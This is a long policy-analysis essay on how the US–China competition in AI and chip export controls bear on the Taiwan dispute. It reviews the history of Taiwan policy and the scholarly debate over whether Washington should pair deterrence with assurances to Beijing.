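# Reassuring China about Taiwan while competing in AI: the proposed measures, their credibility and their critics

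## How did competition in AI become tied to the dispute over Taiwan?

The United States and China lead in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military power. Since 2022 Washington has restricted China's access to the advanced chips that AI systems run on. Factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. China claims Taiwan as its territory, has not ruled out taking it by force, and objects to American support for Taiwan.

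Some analysts propose that Washington keep competing in AI but also offer reassurance, meaning words or acts intended to convince a rival that it will not be harmed if it refrains from force. Washington would try to convince Beijing that American progress in AI is not a step toward changing Taiwan's status. The main proposals are more restrained rhetoric, a reaffirmed Taiwan policy, restrictions on chip sales with stated conditions for lifting them, military crisis channels, and limits on AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Understanding them requires some knowledge of the Taiwan dispute, which is decades older than the competition in AI.

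### Taiwan's status since 1949

The Qing Empire, the predecessor of modern China, ceded Taiwan to Japan in 1895. When Japan lost the Second World War in 1945, the Republic of China, which then governed the mainland, took control of the island. Four years later that government lost a civil war to the Communist Party, which founded the People's Republic of China in Beijing, and retreated to Taiwan. The People's Republic has never controlled Taiwan, as the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan Defense and Military Issues* (2026) notes. The island was under martial law until 1987 and held its first direct presidential election in 1996. Its elected leaders now govern 23.3 million people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026). Diplomats call the present arrangement, in which Taiwan governs itself without formal independence while Beijing claims the island, the status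 quo.

Under its one-China principle, Beijing holds that there is only one China, that Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and that the People's Republic is its sole legal government. Xi Jinping, China's leader, says he would rather bring the island under Beijing's control peacefully, but he refuses to rule out an attack.

President Lai Ching-te, in office since May 2024, says Taiwan is already a sovereign country. His foreign ministry responded to Xi in September 2026 that only the people of Taiwan can decide its future, as Chew reported in *Trump and Xi didn’t ‘talk much’ about Taiwan* (2026). By contrast, the largest opposition party, the Kuomintang, wants to lower tensions by engaging with Beijing and remains open to eventual unification with a democratic mainland.

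Washington's one-China *policy* differs from Beijing's one-China *principle*. The United States recognises the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China and keeps only unofficial relations with Taiwan. It acknowledges Beijing's claim to the island without endorsing it, and takes no position on who holds sovereignty there. Beijing says that every country that has diplomatic relations with it has accepted its principle. Congress rejects this and has urged American and European governments to stress the difference in public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025).

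No single text sets out the American policy. Officials say that five documents guide it:

- The Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, which followed President Richard Nixon's visit to China. The United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait regarded Taiwan as part of one China, did not challenge that view, and affirmed its interest in a peaceful settlement.
- The Normalization Communiqué of 1978, in which Washington agreed to recognise the People's Republic from January 1979. It broke off official relations with Taipei at the same time and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan a year later.
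- The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979. Congress provided for the sale of the arms that Taiwan needs to defend itself, and made it American policy to maintain the capacity to resist force or coercion against the island.
- The August 17 Communiqué of 1982. With Beijing's stated policy of peaceful reunification "in mind", the United States said that it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually.
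- The Six Assurances of 1982, in which President Ronald Reagan told Taiwan's president what Washington had *not* conceded in those talks. It had agreed to no end date for arms sales, no prior consultation with Beijing about them, no mediation, no revision of the Taiwan Relations Act and no position on sovereignty, and it would never press Taiwan to negotiate.

The two texts of 1982, one for Beijing and one for Taipei, came within five weeks of each other. The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan’s Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026) recounts that Washington published the text for Beijing but kept the original wording of the Six Assurances to Taipei secret until it declassified the cables in 2020, and that administrations since then have listed the assurances among the documents that guide the policy. The United States was therefore already trying to reassure both sides at once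 more than forty years ago, and each side has reason to be suspicious of the text meant for the other.

The Taiwan Relations Act also leaves open whether American forces would defend Taiwan against a Chinese attack, and the practice of not saying is called strategic ambiguity. The usual rationale is that it gives both Beijing and Taipei a reason for caution, because Beijing must reckon with American intervention and Taipei cannot count on it. The policy depends heavily on exact wording, which is why Xi pressed President Donald Trump in 2026 to say that the United States "opposes" Taiwan independence.

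### Why the chips matter

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Unlike an ordinary, general-purpose processor, a GPU can perform a great many calculations at the same time, which AI requires. Developers use the chips for training and inference. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from a commission that advises Congress on China, defines training as the stage in which a model processes enormous amounts of text, images or other data until it can recognise patterns and make predictions. It defines inference as the stage in which the trained model applies what it has learned to new tasks, such as answering a user's question. Training often takes the most computing power. A country with fewer or weaker chips can still build AI systems, but it will train them more slowly, serve fewer users, or both.

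The American firm Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips but has them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry, makes chips for both Nvidia and its rivals. It took 75% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world’s chips* (2026).

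That number covers all contract-made chips, including simple ones in cars and appliances, so it understates how much AI depends on TSMC. The US Department of Commerce estimated in April 2024 that TSMC made more than 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which process information rather than store it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade and Economic Relations* (2026), which dates from November, still puts Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chips at about 90%.

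TSMC is building plants in Arizona, and Trump went there on December 4, 2026 for the groundbreaking of the fifth phase. The site began making chips for Nvidia's GPUs in 2025. But a finished AI chip also needs advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory closely enough for data to move quickly between them. Arizona's chips still had to go to Taiwan for this step. In *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) thought the United States was unlikely to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

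### What the United States restricts

Export controls are rules that require a government licence to sell certain goods abroad. Broadly, the American controls cover AI chips above a set level of performance and the machines Chinese firms would need to make such chips themselves. They also bar any firm in the world that uses American technology, including TSMC, from making certain chips for certain Chinese customers. Washington has revised the rules repeatedly, both tightening and loosening them, since the first broad package of October 2022.

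The chip dispute is tied to the Taiwan dispute because American regulation applies to foreign firms. It determines which Chinese companies a factory in Taiwan may serve, and Beijing regards that factory as standing on Chinese soil. Companies can evade the restrictions, and Huawei, China's leading chip designer, reportedly obtained AI chips from TSMC through proxies in 2024. But the restrictions have still changed who depends on whom.

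For years many observers believed that a "silicon shield" protected Taiwan, because China needed the island's chips as much as everyone else did and would not risk wrecking the factories in a war. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that export controls have weakened this protection. The less China can buy from Taiwan's most advanced production lines, the less it would lose if they stopped, while the potential loss to the United States grows every year. This seems right for AI chips, but a war would also put at risk all of the mainland and Hong Kong's trade with Taiwan, which came to $263.7 billion in 2025.

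### Three ways Beijing might read the competition

Those who favour reassurance worry about how Chinese leaders interpret all this, and three readings come up most often.

One reading of the US chip export controls is that they are an attempt to hold China back by denying it a technology made on an island that Beijing considers its own. The head of Huawei's cloud business conceded in 2024 that China had limited computing power, and the chief executive of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, has called the lack of advanced chips his company's most significant challenge. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick fear that Beijing could respond by cutting off the American supply too. They also fear it would have a reason to act soon, because a cutoff would do less damage once the chip plants in Arizona could operate independently.

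Sherry Hsiao doubts that chips drive Beijing's interest in Taiwan. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026, she points out that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on local companies' use of overseas foundries, including TSMC, for advanced chips. This is good evidence against the idea that China wants to seize TSMC's factories, since a government planning to do so would be unlikely to stop its own companies from using them first. It is weaker evidence against the fear that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe, because a China that no longer needed TSMC could stop its production with less harm to itself.

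Beijing might also conclude that Washington now has a motive to keep Taiwan permanently separate from the mainland. The one-China policy rests on the claim that the United States wants the dispute resolved peacefully but leaves the outcome to the two sides. That claim is harder to believe when the American AI industry depends on the island's factories. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform alone relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan. Hsiao's main argument is that AI has raised Taiwan's importance for Washington more than for Beijing, and she recommends that American officials use this dependence to argue for stability in the strait, including to Beijing. But a Chinese official who already believes that the United States uses Taiwan as a "pawn" to "contain" China, as Beijing has long claimed, might take that argument as an admission that Washington has a motive to keep Taiwan separate.

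American conduct in 2026 gives this reading mixed support. Trump has held up a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan and called it "a very good negotiating chip". One would not expect a president who had resolved never to give up the island to talk that way. If production is successfully moved to Arizona, the motive would weaken further.

The remaining worry is about military superiority. Some American officials and company heads expect AI systems that match or outperform people at most tasks, and they expect the first country to build them to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist it. If Chinese leaders came to share that expectation, they might prefer to act before the lead became irreversible. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay by a critic of the chip controls, describes a scenario in which Beijing moves against Taiwan, when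 it otherwise would not have, because it believes American companies using TSMC's chips are close to building such a system.

The essay offers this as a scenario and cites no evidence of such thinking in Beijing. It also plays down the military side of Chinese AI, arguing that the leading developers are civilian companies with few or no links to the armed forces. But procurement records show that units connected to the Chinese military repeatedly sought Nvidia's advanced chips between 2019 and 2025 for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development, according to a congressional commission's annual report, which 吳 summarised in *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The records support the case for the controls. They also make the essay's fear somewhat more plausible, because an army that wants these chips for military use is likely to see a rival's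 much larger supply as militarily important.

However, the scenario requires China to feel hopelessly behind, and by most estimates the American lead is only a few months. Chinese developers appeared to narrow it further in the summer of 2026. Outsiders also know little about what Xi expects from AI, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call it debatable whether he thinks human-level systems are near.

Analysts dispute how much weight any of these readings carries in Beijing's decisions, and even Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect political motives to come first.

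### Five measures and three dangers

Each of the three readings could contribute to a decision by Chinese leaders to go to war now rather than wait. War could also begin by accident. Chinese aircraft and ships operate around Taiwan daily, and a collision or a misread manoeuvre could draw in American forces. However a war began, China and the United States, both nuclear-armed, could escalate it well beyond what either had intended. The proposed measures differ in which of these dangers they address.

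| Measure | What it would involve | Danger it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained rhetoric | American officials stop presenting AI as a contest for dominance over China | Deliberate decision for war |
| Reaffirmed Taiwan policy | Washington restates its one-China policy and its opposition to unilateral changes by either side | Deliberate decision for war |
| Export controls with an off-ramp | Washington states in advance the condition on which it will ease or lift a restriction | Deliberate decision for war |
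| Crisis channels | The two militaries or governments keep standing lines and meetings for use during an incident | Accidental clash |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | Both governments restrict the role of AI in warning of an attack and in deciding on nuclear use | Escalation once fighting has begun |

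## Why reassure a rival you are trying to deter?

Restrained rhetoric, a reaffirmed Taiwan policy and export controls with an off-ramp all rest on the assumption that Washington can make war less attractive to Beijing by promising restraint. Such a promise seems to conflict with deterrence, which prevents an act by making the other side fear the consequences, because it appears to reduce that fear. The case for promising restraint anyway starts from an old observation about how threats work.

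### A threat has to leave a choice

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice. "One more step and I shoot" is a conditional threat, which its maker will carry out only if the rival takes a named action. It stops people only if they believe that stopping will save them. Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop and may have a good reason to charge. Schelling admitted that he sometimes used vague threats of his own anger on his children, and that one of these lost all its force when a second child pointed out that he was already angry.

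He applied the point to surprise attack. If a government believes that its enemy is about to strike regardless of what the government does, the enemy's weapons no longer deter it but give it a reason to strike first.

A guard who threatens to shoot an intruder for coming closer also promises not to shoot if the intruder stays back. Schelling thought that people forget this promise because it usually goes unstated. The guard demonstrates it every day that the intruder stays back and nobody shoots. Getting a rival to *do* something is harder, because the rival must trust that one concession will not bring a demand for another. Pauly (2024) calls this problem the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*.

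The example of the guard does not fit Taiwan very well. Beijing fears that arms sales and official visits will gradually make the island's separation permanent, and a day without either does not show that this process has stopped. Washington therefore has to state and demonstrate an assurance that is implicit in Schelling's simplest case.

### How the argument applies to Taiwan

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taipei, and China responded with large military exercises around the island. Two months later Christensen, Fravel and colleagues (2022) complained in *How to Avoid a War Over Taiwan* that strategists on all sides seemed to have forgotten Schelling's lesson. Fourteen American China specialists signed a companion paper, the Task Force on U.S.-China Policy's *Avoiding War Over Taiwan* (2022). Three of them, Glaser, Weiss and Christensen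 (2023), developed the argument a year later in *Taiwan and the True Sources of Deterrence*. By then, according to a Taipei Times editorial (2023), assurance had become "the concept of the moment".

The argument depends on the premise that Chinese leaders would rather fight than lose Taiwan for good, because recovering the island is central to the party's claim to legitimacy. The Task Force thought Chinese leaders would consider an American policy of permanent separation worse than a war.

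A further premise is that Beijing doubts whether holding back will protect it from that loss. Glaser and colleagues found many reasons for this doubt in American conduct. President Joe Biden repeatedly said that the United States would defend Taiwan, and told reporters in November 2021 that the island "is independent". Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, described Taiwan as a critical node in the chain of islands off China's coast, which implied that Washington could not accept unification even if Taiwan agreed to it. Biden's officials also did not repeat earlier administrations' assurance that the United States would accept any settlement the two sides reached peacefully.

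An example with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. Suppose Beijing rates the harm of the status quo at 0, of a war at 40 and of permanently losing Taiwan at 100. If it sees a 50% chance of losing Taiwan even if it holds back, the expected harm of holding back is 50, so war looks better to Beijing. Washington can change this by helping to raise the harm of war above 50 with better defences, or by using assurances to bring the perceived chance of loss below 40%. But weapons can affect both numbers. If new deployments raise the harm of war to 60 but also persuade Beijing that its chance of losing the island is now 65%, war still looks better.

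Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro generalize this effect in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021). They argue that power makes a state's threats more credible and its assurances less so, because a state that can easily punish defiance can as easily punish a rival that has complied. They tested the idea on a nationally representative sample of Americans, who read about an imaginary confrontation in which China made demands of the United States. Respondents believed China's threats more and its assurances less when the scenario gave China more power, and believed its assurances more when the scenario gave it a record of restraint. They were most willing to accept China's demands when both its threats and its assurances were credible.

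Ordinary Americans' responses to an imagined Chinese demand are only indirect evidence of how leaders in Beijing think. But Cebul and colleagues also cite Mao Zedong's distrust of American assurances. After American troops crossed into North Korea on October 7, 1950, Mao concluded that war with the United States was inevitable, dismissed later American promises of restraint, and entered the Korean War. This account of Mao's thinking comes from Christensen, who applied the same logic to Taiwan thirty years after publishing it.

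Glaser and colleagues want Washington to keep strengthening Taiwan's defences and to disperse its own forces in the region. Alongside this they ask it to:

- explain its one-China policy in a full speech by the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The speech would say that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, does not seek to use the island to contain China, and will accept any outcome that both sides reach peacefully and Taiwan's people approve;
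- stop referring to Taiwan as a country, an ally or a strategic asset, and correct slips quickly;
- encourage Beijing and Taipei to resume talks;
- object if Taipei moves toward formal independence, and let Beijing know when it has objected in private;
- keep the Speaker of the House and other top office-holders from visiting the island.

The authors regard the proposed measures as assurances, not rewards. An assurance, in their sense, only confirms that the threat is conditional, so Washington can give it without asking for anything in return.

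### Why some assurances persuade more than others

Beijing has heard most of these assurances before. A government that secretly meant to detach Taiwan would also deny it, so a denial by itself proves little. Beijing needs a costly signal, an act that a government with hostile intentions would be unwilling to imitate. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of reassurance on such signals in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and used it to discuss how the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev tried to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

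Suppose Beijing believes there is a 50% chance that Washington means to detach Taiwan. Out of 200 possible American governments, it would then expect 100 to be sincere about the one-China policy and 100 to be insincere. If 90 of the sincere governments and 80 of the insincere ones would make a soothing statement, hearing that statement lowers Beijing's suspicion only from 50% to about 47% (80 of 170). If 60 of the sincere governments but only 10 of the insincere ones would adopt a measure that requires a sacrifice, seeing that measure adopted lowers suspicion from 50% to about 14% (10 of 70). These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

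| Signal | Sincere governments that send it | Insincere governments that send it | Suspicion if Beijing sees it | Suspicion if Beijing does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing statement | 90% | 80% | about 47% | about 67% |
| Costly measure | 60% | 10% | about 14% | about 69% |

In the earlier calculation, war was the better choice for Beijing whenever it saw more than a 40% chance of losing Taiwan. If we assume that an American government that wanted to detach the island would succeed, Beijing would still put that chance above 40% after the statement, but well below 40% after the measure.

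The last column shows that when almost every government makes the reassuring statement, suspicion of one that omits it rises to about 67%. This helps to explain why Glaser and colleagues worry so much about phrases that American officials have stopped using. Washington may do little good by making such statements but a fair amount of harm by omitting them.

A costly signal also achieves less when Beijing already strongly distrusts Washington. If Beijing starts 90% sure that Washington is insincere, the same costly measure still leaves it 60% sure.

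Suitable measures may not exist. Offensive realists, who expect states to assume the worst about one another, argue that any restraint dangerous enough to be convincing is too dangerous for a well-meaning state to risk, because a hostile state could safely fake anything less. Kydd's answer is to start with a restraint of middling importance. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) presents his model as a two-round game in which each player either cooperates or does not. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other's cooperation. For a hostile player, those two values are reversed. Either type loses 1 if it cooperates and the other does not, and gets 0 if neither cooperates.

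Both kinds of player therefore run the same risk when they cooperate, but only the hostile one gives up a gain. So the first exchange can always be sized so that benign players will cooperate and hostile ones will not. With these payoffs, and a 25% chance that the other player is benign, the first exchange must be worth more than half as much as the second, but less than the second. Hostile players will cooperate in a smaller exchange so that they can cheat later, and benign players will not risk a larger one. If the chance is 10%, the range narrows to between a fifth and a quarter of the second exchange's value.

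When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, the mechanism worked, but less well than the theory predicts. Benign players identified one another best at middling stakes, as Kydd expected, but even then much doubt remained and many pairs of benign players ended up competing. Low initial trust also made cooperation much harder, whereas in Kydd's model players can overcome it by starting with smaller stakes. A laboratory game differs greatly from the dispute over Taiwan, but this last result should worry advocates of reassurance because Washington and Beijing begin with little trust.

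By this standard, most of the requests to Washington are more like soothing statements than costly signals. An insincere government could easily give a speech. A public rebuke of Taipei comes closer to a costly signal, because it would damage the cause such a government wanted to advance.

### Is there a security dilemma at all?

Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024), in *Scared Strait*, accept that deterrence requires assurances as well as threats, and they support stronger defences and more dialogue across the strait. But they object that Glaser and colleagues have misdiagnosed the dispute. In a security dilemma, steps that one side takes for its own defence look threatening to the other, although neither wants to attack. They say the United States and China may be in a security dilemma, but China and Taiwan are not. Beijing openly seeks political control of the island. Kuo and colleagues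 conclude that concessions to a government so determined to change the status quo will only invite more aggression, and that Taiwan needs to show strength.

In the full exchange, which Foreign Affairs published as *How Should America Deter China From Attacking Taiwan?* (2024), Kuo and colleagues also object to equating an American official who mistakenly calls Taiwan a country with a Chinese fleet that rehearses a blockade. They argue that asking Washington and Taipei to do the reassuring supports Beijing's story that others cause the tension. They add that Washington has already tried reassurance, through decades of economic, political and even security engagement from the 1990s on, which produced a stronger China with the same complaints. In their view, an assurance can quickly become a concession if the other side does not return it. They think China should offer the assurances because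 it is the party most able to break its word. Until it does, they want Washington to punish or ostracise it, and they suggest closer military coordination with Taiwan and wider international involvement in the dispute.

Glaser, Weiss and Christensen published a reply alongside the critique. They wrote that they had asked Washington only to make its long-standing positions believable again, not to make concessions, and that those positions had helped to keep the peace for decades. They also argued that assurances can be useful with rivals that aren't peaceful, because even a government that threatens to overturn the status quo by force can attack out of fear. The United States never has to assure Canada, they added, because it has no reason to threaten Canada.

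Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "security dilemma". Under the strict definition, which Yoder and Haynes also use, both sides have benign intentions, and Kuo and colleagues are right that Beijing's aims toward Taiwan do not qualify. Glaser and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any situation in which strength makes promises harder to believe. Their argument does not depend on the term, because it requires only that Beijing could both fear losing Taiwan and want to acquire it.

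Both sides overstate the historical evidence. The disappointing results of trade and engagement are only weak evidence against the 2023 proposal, because neither was an assurance tied to a threat. Peace since 1979 does not show that the assurances worked, because China lacked the means to invade for most of that time.

*Deterrence, Assurance and China's Agency in its Taiwan Policy*, a reply by the China scholar Steve Tsang in The Asan Forum, centres on that change in capability. It describes two routes to war. In one, Taipei formally declares independence and Beijing feels bound to respond. Tsang considers the advice of Glaser and colleagues wise for this case. In the other, nobody provokes Beijing, and Xi Jinping uses force because he has made Taiwan part of a programme of national rejuvenation that he wants to complete by the end of 2049. Assurances about independence do not address that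 motive. Tsang argues that they may even strengthen it if Western governments promise to respect the one-China principle while Beijing is trying to substitute that principle for their own one-China policies.

Tsang also doubts that military deterrence works on Xi, who has concentrated so much power that no general can safely tell him an attack would fail. Tsang believes Xi does respond to danger to his own position. As evidence he cites late 2022, when Xi stood by his strict Covid policy through the first protests but dropped it once some protesters appeared to challenge his authority. Tsang therefore wants Washington to organise its allies behind a threat to wreck China's economy with sanctions if it attacks Taiwan. Because the sanctions would also hurt the countries imposing them, Beijing could be fairly sure that those countries would not act without cause.

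Even this plan includes an assurance that Washington seeks peace, not Taiwanese statehood. The plan also depends on China remaining closely tied to Western economies, and export controls may weaken its threat in the same way they may have weakened Taiwan's silicon shield.

Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, argues in *Deterrence in the Absence of Reassurance is a Dangerous Game* that analysts pay far too much attention to the military balance. He thinks Beijing's most vital interest is preventing Taiwan's permanent separation, which matters more to it than avoiding defeat in an attempt to seize the island. A first defeat would probably begin a long struggle, while permanent loss would set off nationalist anger that would almost certainly bring down the leadership. He therefore argues that if American forces appear to support permanent separation,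 adding more of them makes an attack more likely.

Swaine and Tsang both think that Chinese leaders care above all about staying in power, but they disagree about what would endanger it. Swaine points to the loss of Taiwan, while Tsang points first to economic collapse. Neither can observe Xi's calculation directly, and Swaine's confidence that a leader could survive a failed invasion seems hard to justify. Swaine (2025) has since gone further, arguing that Taiwan is an important but not a vital American interest and would not justify war with China. The Quincy Institute's *Beyond Strategic Ambiguity* proposes strengthening assurances for a period before Washington eventually rules out military intervention. It concedes that Beijing might then decide it could take the island by force, which the paper describes as unlikely "yet not inconceivable".

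This goes well beyond what Glaser and colleagues want, since they would keep the threat. American specialists remained divided in 2026. A Brookings Institution collection by Hass, Blanchette and colleagues (2026) includes chapters by Glaser on diplomacy, Matthew Turpin in favour of greater clarity, and Jennifer Kavanagh on how the United States could stay out.

### Telling a fearful China from an ambitious one

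The two views of Beijing lead to different predictions, at least in principle. A fearful government should ease its pressure when Washington and Taipei show restraint, and American weakness should reassure it. An ambitious government should keep up the pressure or take the restraint as encouragement, and it should see American weakness as an opportunity.

Some observers expected the war in Iran to tempt China into attacking Taiwan while American forces were depleted. In *The War in Iran and Cross-Strait Stability*, Yoder (2026) thought an attack remained unlikely, because Beijing believes time is on its side and has less to fear from a weaker United States. China has not attacked since, which is consistent with his view. It is also consistent with an ambitious government that is not ready to attack or is still deterred by the remaining American forces.

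Beijing could send costly signals of its own. Yoder and Haynes list acts that require a large sacrifice from an expansionist state but little from a contented one, such as cutting military spending, investing in mainly defensive weapons and passing up easy chances to expand. Glaser and colleagues suggest two that concern Taiwan. China could again keep its aircraft and ships on its own side of the strait's centreline, as it tacitly did for two decades. It could also amend its Anti-Secession Law of 2005, which permits force if possibilities for peaceful reunification "should be completely exhausted". That clause lets Beijing attack even if Taipei does nothing. A China that feared only Taiwanese independence would lose little by replacing the clause with a promise not to use force unless Taiwan declared independence.

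So far the record points more toward ambition than advocates of assurance would like. In 1993 Beijing offered a unified Taiwan control of its own political, military and financial affairs, and pledged to station no troops there. Beijing had dropped the first promise from its policy paper by 2000 and the second by 2022. The Task Force itself judged that the exercises after Pelosi's visit were "clearly pre-planned" and that Beijing used the visit to establish a new normal. According to *Trump's Taiwan Gamble*, China held its largest drills around Taiwan to date at the end of December 2025, and many observers saw them as a blockade rehearsal. Still, a government that feared losing the island might hold such drills as a warning, and Beijing has set no firm deadline for unification. Most of this evidence would fit a government motivated by both ambition and fear.

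If ambition dominates, assurance alone will fail. Using the earlier invented scale, suppose that an ambitious Beijing puts the harm of living with the status quo at 45 and the harm of war still at 40. It will attack even if it is certain that Washington will never detach Taiwan, and only a stronger defence can change that. Suppose that defence raises the harm of war to 70. If Beijing sees a 50% chance of losing the island while it holds back, the average harm of holding back is 72.5, and it still attacks. If a costly signal has cut that chance to 14%, the average is about 53, and it waits. Assurance is therefore useful against an ambitious rival only once the threat is strong enough to make the status quo better than war, and it can then decide the outcome.

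A formal model by Kydd and Roseanne McManus, in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017), has the compatible result that assurances are necessary only where war would follow without them, either because a side places too little value on outcomes between winning and losing or because power is shifting. The status quo over Taiwan is one of those in-between outcomes. Shifting power raises the commitment problem, which is the difficulty of believing a promise that its maker will later have the power and the motive to break. A growing American lead in AI could make this problem worse.

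Glaser and colleagues offer another reason to give assurances, which holds even if Beijing doesn't believe them. To spread out its forces, the United States needs access to bases in Japan, the Philippines and South Korea, and those governments will be more reluctant to grant it if Washington or Taipei appears to be the one upsetting the peace. If Beijing is ambitious, that access matters more than anything Washington says to it. Kuo and colleagues' warning about concessions then applies mainly to measures that would leave Taiwan or American forces weaker in a war, such as a halt to arms sales, and not to a speech on the one-China policy, which would leave the island's missiles in place.

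## Would more restrained talk about AI and chips reassure Beijing?

American officials talk about AI and Taiwan in two ways that could alarm Beijing. They describe AI as a contest in which the United States must dominate China, and Taiwan as a military position or a source of chips that the United States must not lose. Advocates of restraint want less of both, but describing Taiwan this way worries them more.

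### Why asset talk could do more harm

Officially, Washington objects to the use of force against Taiwan but not to unification itself. Talk of an AI race doesn't contradict this, because a country determined to lead in AI could still accept a union that Taiwan's people had freely chosen. Talk of Taiwan as a strategic asset is harder to reconcile with it. The island's location and factories would be as useful to China after a peaceful union as after an invasion, and probably more so, since a war might wreck the factories. An official who cites them as the reason for supporting Taiwan is therefore giving a reason to oppose unification in any form. A Chinese leader who believes that official has less to gain by waiting for a peaceful union.

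Glaser and colleagues drew this inference from Ely Ratner's remarks about Taiwan's place in the island chain. Swaine (2025) applied it to Congress, warning members against bills that treat Taiwan as critical to America's defence posture and "hence to be kept separate from China".

One way to sort officials' statements is to ask whether their reasons for backing Taiwan would still apply if its voters approved unification in a free referendum. Concerns about chips or sea lanes would still apply, while concerns about peace or the voters' consent would not.

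The distinction becomes less clear if American leadership in AI depends on Taiwan's factories, because talk of an AI race then implies the same motive for keeping the island out of China's control. Paul Triolo judged in The Cairo Review in 2025 that officials in Beijing knew of the American belief in a decisive strategic advantage but had probably not thought through its implications. If he is right, talk of a race could become more dangerous once they do.

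### The record from 2021 to 2026

The best-known description of Taiwan as a strategic asset came on December 8, 2021, in written testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee by Ratner (2021), then an assistant secretary of defence. He placed Taiwan at "a critical node within the first island chain", the line of islands running from Japan to the Philippines, and said it anchored a network of allies critical to the defence of vital American interests. He wrote that the administration had affirmed its one-China policy "in part for these strategic reasons", and that the American economy had come to rely on Taiwan for semiconductors.

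At the same hearing, Kritenbrink (2021), the State Department's senior official for East Asia, called Taiwan "a leading democracy, a technological powerhouse, and a force for good". This description is warm but includes no claim about what the United States would lose if Taiwan joined China.

Two days later, The National Interest's *Has Washington's Policy Toward Taiwan Crossed the Rubicon?* (2021) described Ratner's wording as a subtle but seismic shift. *US official signals stunning shift in the way we interpret 'One China'* (2021), in the Quincy Institute's online magazine Responsible Statecraft, called it a "direct abandonment" of the one-China policy. That goes further than the testimony. Ratner never said that Washington would oppose a peaceful union, and he gave strategy as only part of the reason. But he did tie the one-China policy to Taiwan's military value, and that policy is supposed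 to convince Beijing that Washington has no stake in the outcome.

Official race talk is older than that testimony. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, said in its final report of March 2021 that the United States must win the AI competition with China. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every cognitive task. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, so the comparison suggests that AI would be a decisive weapon. This was only advice, but by the following July similar language had appeared in presidential policy. The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025)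 describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and compares it to the space race. In a separate statement at the front of the plan, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction names neither China nor Taiwan, although a later part of the plan covers countering Chinese influence in international bodies. In a White House press release (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable".

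The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025), published in December, combines talk of a race with talk of Taiwan as an asset. Its passage on deterring military threats first calls economic and technological preeminence the surest way to prevent a large war, then turns to Taiwan. It says the island matters "partly because of Taiwan's dominance of semiconductor production", but mostly because it gives access to the Second Island Chain, which lies farther out in the Pacific and includes Guam, and because it splits Northeast and Southeast Asia into separate military theatres. It concludes only that the United States should deter a conflict, "ideally by preserving military overmatch", and repeats that Washington does not support unilateral changes to the status quo. But both reasons for caring about Taiwan would still apply after the imaginary referendum.

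The strategy is harder for Beijing to dismiss than remarks to a committee by Ratner, a Pentagon official, because it sets out the president's position. The Taipei Times found the new strategy's language on Taiwan stronger than that of the 2017 strategy from Trump's first term. The 2017 document mentioned the island three times, all in one sentence of standard diplomatic phrasing, while the new one mentions it eight times across three paragraphs.

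Talk of an AI race continued in 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's September slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and an August essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed actions that speed American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they worry that the United States could provoke it into doing so.

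### What Beijing makes of it

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in August 2022 that Washington wanted to "use Taiwan to contain China". According to Glaser and colleagues, some analysts in Beijing suspected that even American attempts to reopen high-level diplomacy were a cover for preventing peaceful unification. American talk of Taiwan as a strategic asset fits easily with these suspicions. But Wang's accusation came only days after Pelosi's visit to Taipei, and he would very likely have made it whatever Ratner had said the year before.

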